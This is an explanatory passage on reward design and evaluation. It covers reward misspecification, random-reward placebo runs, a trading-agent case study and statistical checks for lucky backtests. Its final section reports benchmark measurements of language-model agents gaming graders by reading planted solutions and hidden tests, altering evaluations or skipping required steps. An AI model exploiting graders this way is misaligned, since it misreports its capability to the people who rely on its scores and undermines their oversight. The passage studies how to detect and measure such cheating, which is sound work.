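| Flat | Flat | Flat | The agent isn't learning |

Performance on the true objective can drop suddenly as agents become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of different abilities on the same flawed rewards, varying network size, training length, action precision and observation accuracy. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in some tasks this shift happened abruptly at a certain level of ability. In the traffic simulator, for example, agents with larger networks learned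 to block the on-ramps, and this could not be predicted from the results of smaller agents.

These experiments used small networks, simulated tasks and hand-built rewards, so they can't tell us how often such drops happen today. But they are a good reason for a designer to repeat the tests whenever the agent becomes more capable, even if the reward hasn't changed.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing each new policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. Different detectors worked best on different tasks, and none was reliable on all of them. This fits what Laidlaw and colleagues later found, that small changes in actions can lead to very different states. A detector can help choose which episodes a person should inspect, but it can't replace measuring the true objective.

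### Training on a placebo

An agent can improve during training for reasons unrelated to the reward. To check for this, the designer can train a second agent the same way but with the outcomes shuffled, so that each decision is paired with another decision's result. If the second agent improves as much as the first, the first agent's improvement didn't come from learning which decisions worked.

The best-known example comes from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, with different rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems by about 29 percentage points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24, and rewarding answers at random raised it by about 21. The random and wrong-answer rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama and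 OLMo.

Random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything on average, because they push each answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues traced the gains from random rewards to GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Suppose rewards can't raise a word's probability further once it has risen by a fifth. A word with a probability of 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, after which high rewards no longer raise its probability but low ones still reduce it. A word at 90% would reach the limit only at 108%, which is impossible, so the limit never applies to it. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does most. For this model, that included working through problems in the style of computer code, a habit associated with correct answers. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards stopped producing reliable gains.

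Later in 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues suggested another explanation, that the same model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could complete the rest word for word for more than half of the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped but random and wrong ones did not. Both explanations can be true, since strengthening a model's habits can also bring out answers it has memorised. Nikhil Chandak and colleagues objected that several papers of this kind had underestimated the untrained model's accuracy.

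At most about 8 points of the 29-point gain depended on using correct rewards instead of random ones, if the effect of correct rewards simply adds to the effect of training with random ones. The full gain therefore can't be taken as proof that the reward was teaching mathematics. Designers should include a run with random rewards in the experiment from the start, along with new test problems, a second family of models and a fair measurement of the untrained model.

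In trading and forecasting, an agent can still improve when trained on shuffled outcomes. A forecaster can learn the base rate, and a trading agent can learn that prices mostly rose. These improvements are real but require no analysis, so the agent trained on real outcomes has to beat the placebo by a clear margin. When several shares move together, the designer should shuffle whole days instead of single results, to preserve the correlation between the shares.

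One placebo run can do well or badly by chance. With 19 placebo runs, an agent that learned nothing from the real outcomes would have a 5% chance of beating all of them.

### A correct reward and a failed agent

The reward may not be at fault when an agent performs badly, though designers often respond by changing it. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, studied a trading problem in which a broker takes orders from an informed trader and from uninformed clients, and has to decide how fast to trade in the market to control its inventory. The best trading speed in every situation is known mathematically, so the researchers could check each part of the system separately.

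They first derived the reward from the broker's payoff, leaving out price moves that average zero, and confirmed numerically that it added up correctly over the 5,000 steps of an episode. Then they trained the agent's network to copy the best action directly, which it did with a typical error of about 2 on a scale from −100 to 100. The network could therefore represent a good policy, at least in the version without uninformed orders, where they ran this check.

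Finally, they trained the agent with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Without uninformed orders, the agent came fairly close to the best policy, with a typical error of 5.5. With random uninformed orders, the error rose to about 20 and the average payoff was −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the best policy.

The likely cause was the critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Wong and Campajola simulated two trading speeds in each of 120 situations, with the same market noise for both. The critic identified the better speed 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet its predictions explained about 93% of the variation in returns, because it could distinguish good situations from bad ones. A designer who checked only that figure would have thought the critic was working well.

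Changing the reward didn't solve the problem. Adding potential-based shaping with the exact value function made each action's average immediate reward depend only on how much worse the action was than the best one. The gain was 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. Multiplying the reward by 100 made all five trained agents worse.

Most designers don't know the best policy for their task, but they can often build a simpler version of the task with a known solution. If the reward is correct in that version and the network can copy the solution, but the agent still can't learn it, the designer should work on the learning method before rewriting the reward.

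### Checking whether a good record is luck

After training, the designer has to decide whether the agent's results could be chance. For a trading agent with a true annual Sharpe ratio of $S$, the measured ratio after $T$ years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt T$. A ratio of 0.5 is therefore twice its standard error only after

$$T=\left(\frac{2}{0.5}\right)^2=16\text{ years.}$$

Corrections for luck such as AIVAT reduce the number of poker hands needed to measure a player's skill, because the odds of every card are known. Nobody knows the odds of a price move, so trading results can't be corrected in the same way.

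Picking the best of many strategies makes the problem worse because of the winner's curse. If 100 independent strategies have no skill, the highest measured Sharpe ratio among them averages about 2.5 after one year and still about 0.8 after ten.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio. It first estimates the ratio that the luckiest of $N$ skill-less strategies would be expected to show,

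$$SR_0=\sigma_{SR}\Big[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)+c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac1{Ne}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma_{SR}$ is the standard deviation of the ratios across the strategies tried, $c\approx0.577$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It then tests whether the chosen strategy's ratio $\widehat{SR}$ is clearly higher:

$$\text{DSR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\widehat{SR}+\frac{g_4-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right).$$

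Here $n$ is the number of daily returns, and both ratios are daily. The skewness $g_3$ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis $g_4$ is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme days are common. The usual standard is a result above 0.95.

Suppose a designer tries 100 independent agents on one year of data, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.5. If its returns are normally distributed, its deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.83, which is too low to pass. If they have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 15, the deflated ratio falls to about 0.78. With normal returns, the agent would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 to pass, or about 1.3 if the record covered ten years.

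The correction works only if $N$ includes every version the designer tried, even abandoned rewards and repeated runs. Fifty sets of reward weights with five training runs each make 250 trials, though similar trials count for less than independent ones. The correction also can't account for a crash that isn't in the data. For example, if an agent sells crash insurance, its returns show no negative skew until the first payout.

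The designer can also test whether picking the best agent on some past data picks a good agent for other data. The designer divides the history into an even number of blocks, say 16, then chooses the best agent on half of them and tests it on the other half. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to do this. Bailey, López de Prado and two colleagues define the probability of backtest overfitting as the share of these splits in which the chosen agent does worse than the median agent on the test half. For agents without skill, it is about 50%, because their results on one half don't predict their results on the other.

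In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022), Berend Gort and colleagues used this test on agents that traded ten cryptocurrencies. They rejected agents with a high estimated probability of overfitting and tried the others on data from May and June 2022, when the market crashed twice. The less overfitted agents had higher returns than the more overfitted ones, an equally weighted portfolio and a market index. But an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from eight weeks of data has a standard error of about 2.5, so the result is weak evidence that the agents had skill.

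A low probability of overfitting can also be misleading. If every agent exploits the same error in the price data, one agent may rank first in every block. The designer still has to inspect the trades and test the final agent on prices recorded after all the choices were made.

### Counting exploited graders

A language-model agent may get a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Researchers repeatedly measured how often this happens in 2026, and the rates they found range from zero to more than 70%, partly because they counted different things.

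*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts a run as a hack if its log shows any of six kinds of behaviour, such as using leaked answers, changing the evaluation or skipping required steps. Among 13 models from 2024 and 2025, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but had less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Each model completed about 75 runs, so an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The benchmark's fixed rules can also miss new kinds of exploit, although a manual check of 50 unflagged runs found none.

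A different approach is to deliberately give agents a chance to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put reference solutions and hidden tests where agents could find them in 89 programming tasks, and automatically recorded whether each agent accessed them. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed them.

| Model | No warning | General warning not to exploit weaknesses | Told not to read the folder |
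|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

A general warning reduced the rate for four of the five models but didn't bring it close to zero. The apparent rise for Gemini, the fifth, is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it may be chance. A designer can't name a weakness that nobody has found, so only a general warning could cover it.

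Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they detect only the planted shortcuts. But the first column may also count some behaviour that isn't clearly cheating, since the notice in the folder, as reproduced in the paper, describes the files without forbidding anyone to read them. The benchmark also ranks models differently from other benchmarks. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues compared across benchmarks, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on theirs and least often on ImpossibleBench, where no honest solution can pass. A model's hacking rate therefore depends on the task.

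In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs on existing benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent didn't solve the intended task, and a "violation" only if there is also evidence that the agent deliberately used an exploit that affected the grade. An agent that puts correct tests in the wrong file may get an unearned pass without committing a violation. The distinction matters for repairs because an honest mistake that passes suggests the grader is weak.

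On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 committed violations on 24% of the tasks it passed. The rate rose to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't credit the falls to better alignment, because access to leaked solutions differed between the recorded runs. They also judged only runs that passed, so their figures leave out failed attempts to cheat.

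The count also depends on how much the judge can see. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared a detector that used the evaluation system's own records with one that read only the agent's transcript. The first was right in 96% of the cases it decided, and the second in 36%. The first gave no verdict in 18 of the 144 cases, so it was right in 84% of all cases. The paper also reports hacking in 69% of 456 closely studied runs, but those runs include deliberately elicited exploits and came from a pool of more than 31,000, so the figure isn't a base rate.

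After repairing a grader, the designer should let fresh agents try the task and check that honest solutions still pass. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that blocked the recorded exploit but left the same hidden information available elsewhere. The old exploit failed when replayed, but one of seven new attempts found the other copy. Zheng and colleagues found that running the grader in a separate environment would remove most exposure of several kinds. Isolation doesn't help, however, when the grader accepts work that doesn't meet the task's purpose.

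A capability score can be almost meaningless when questions about cheating are unresolved. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

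| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the cheating attempts out removes the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and judged from other evidence that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. All three estimates also count a successful cheating attempt as an honest success if nobody detects it.
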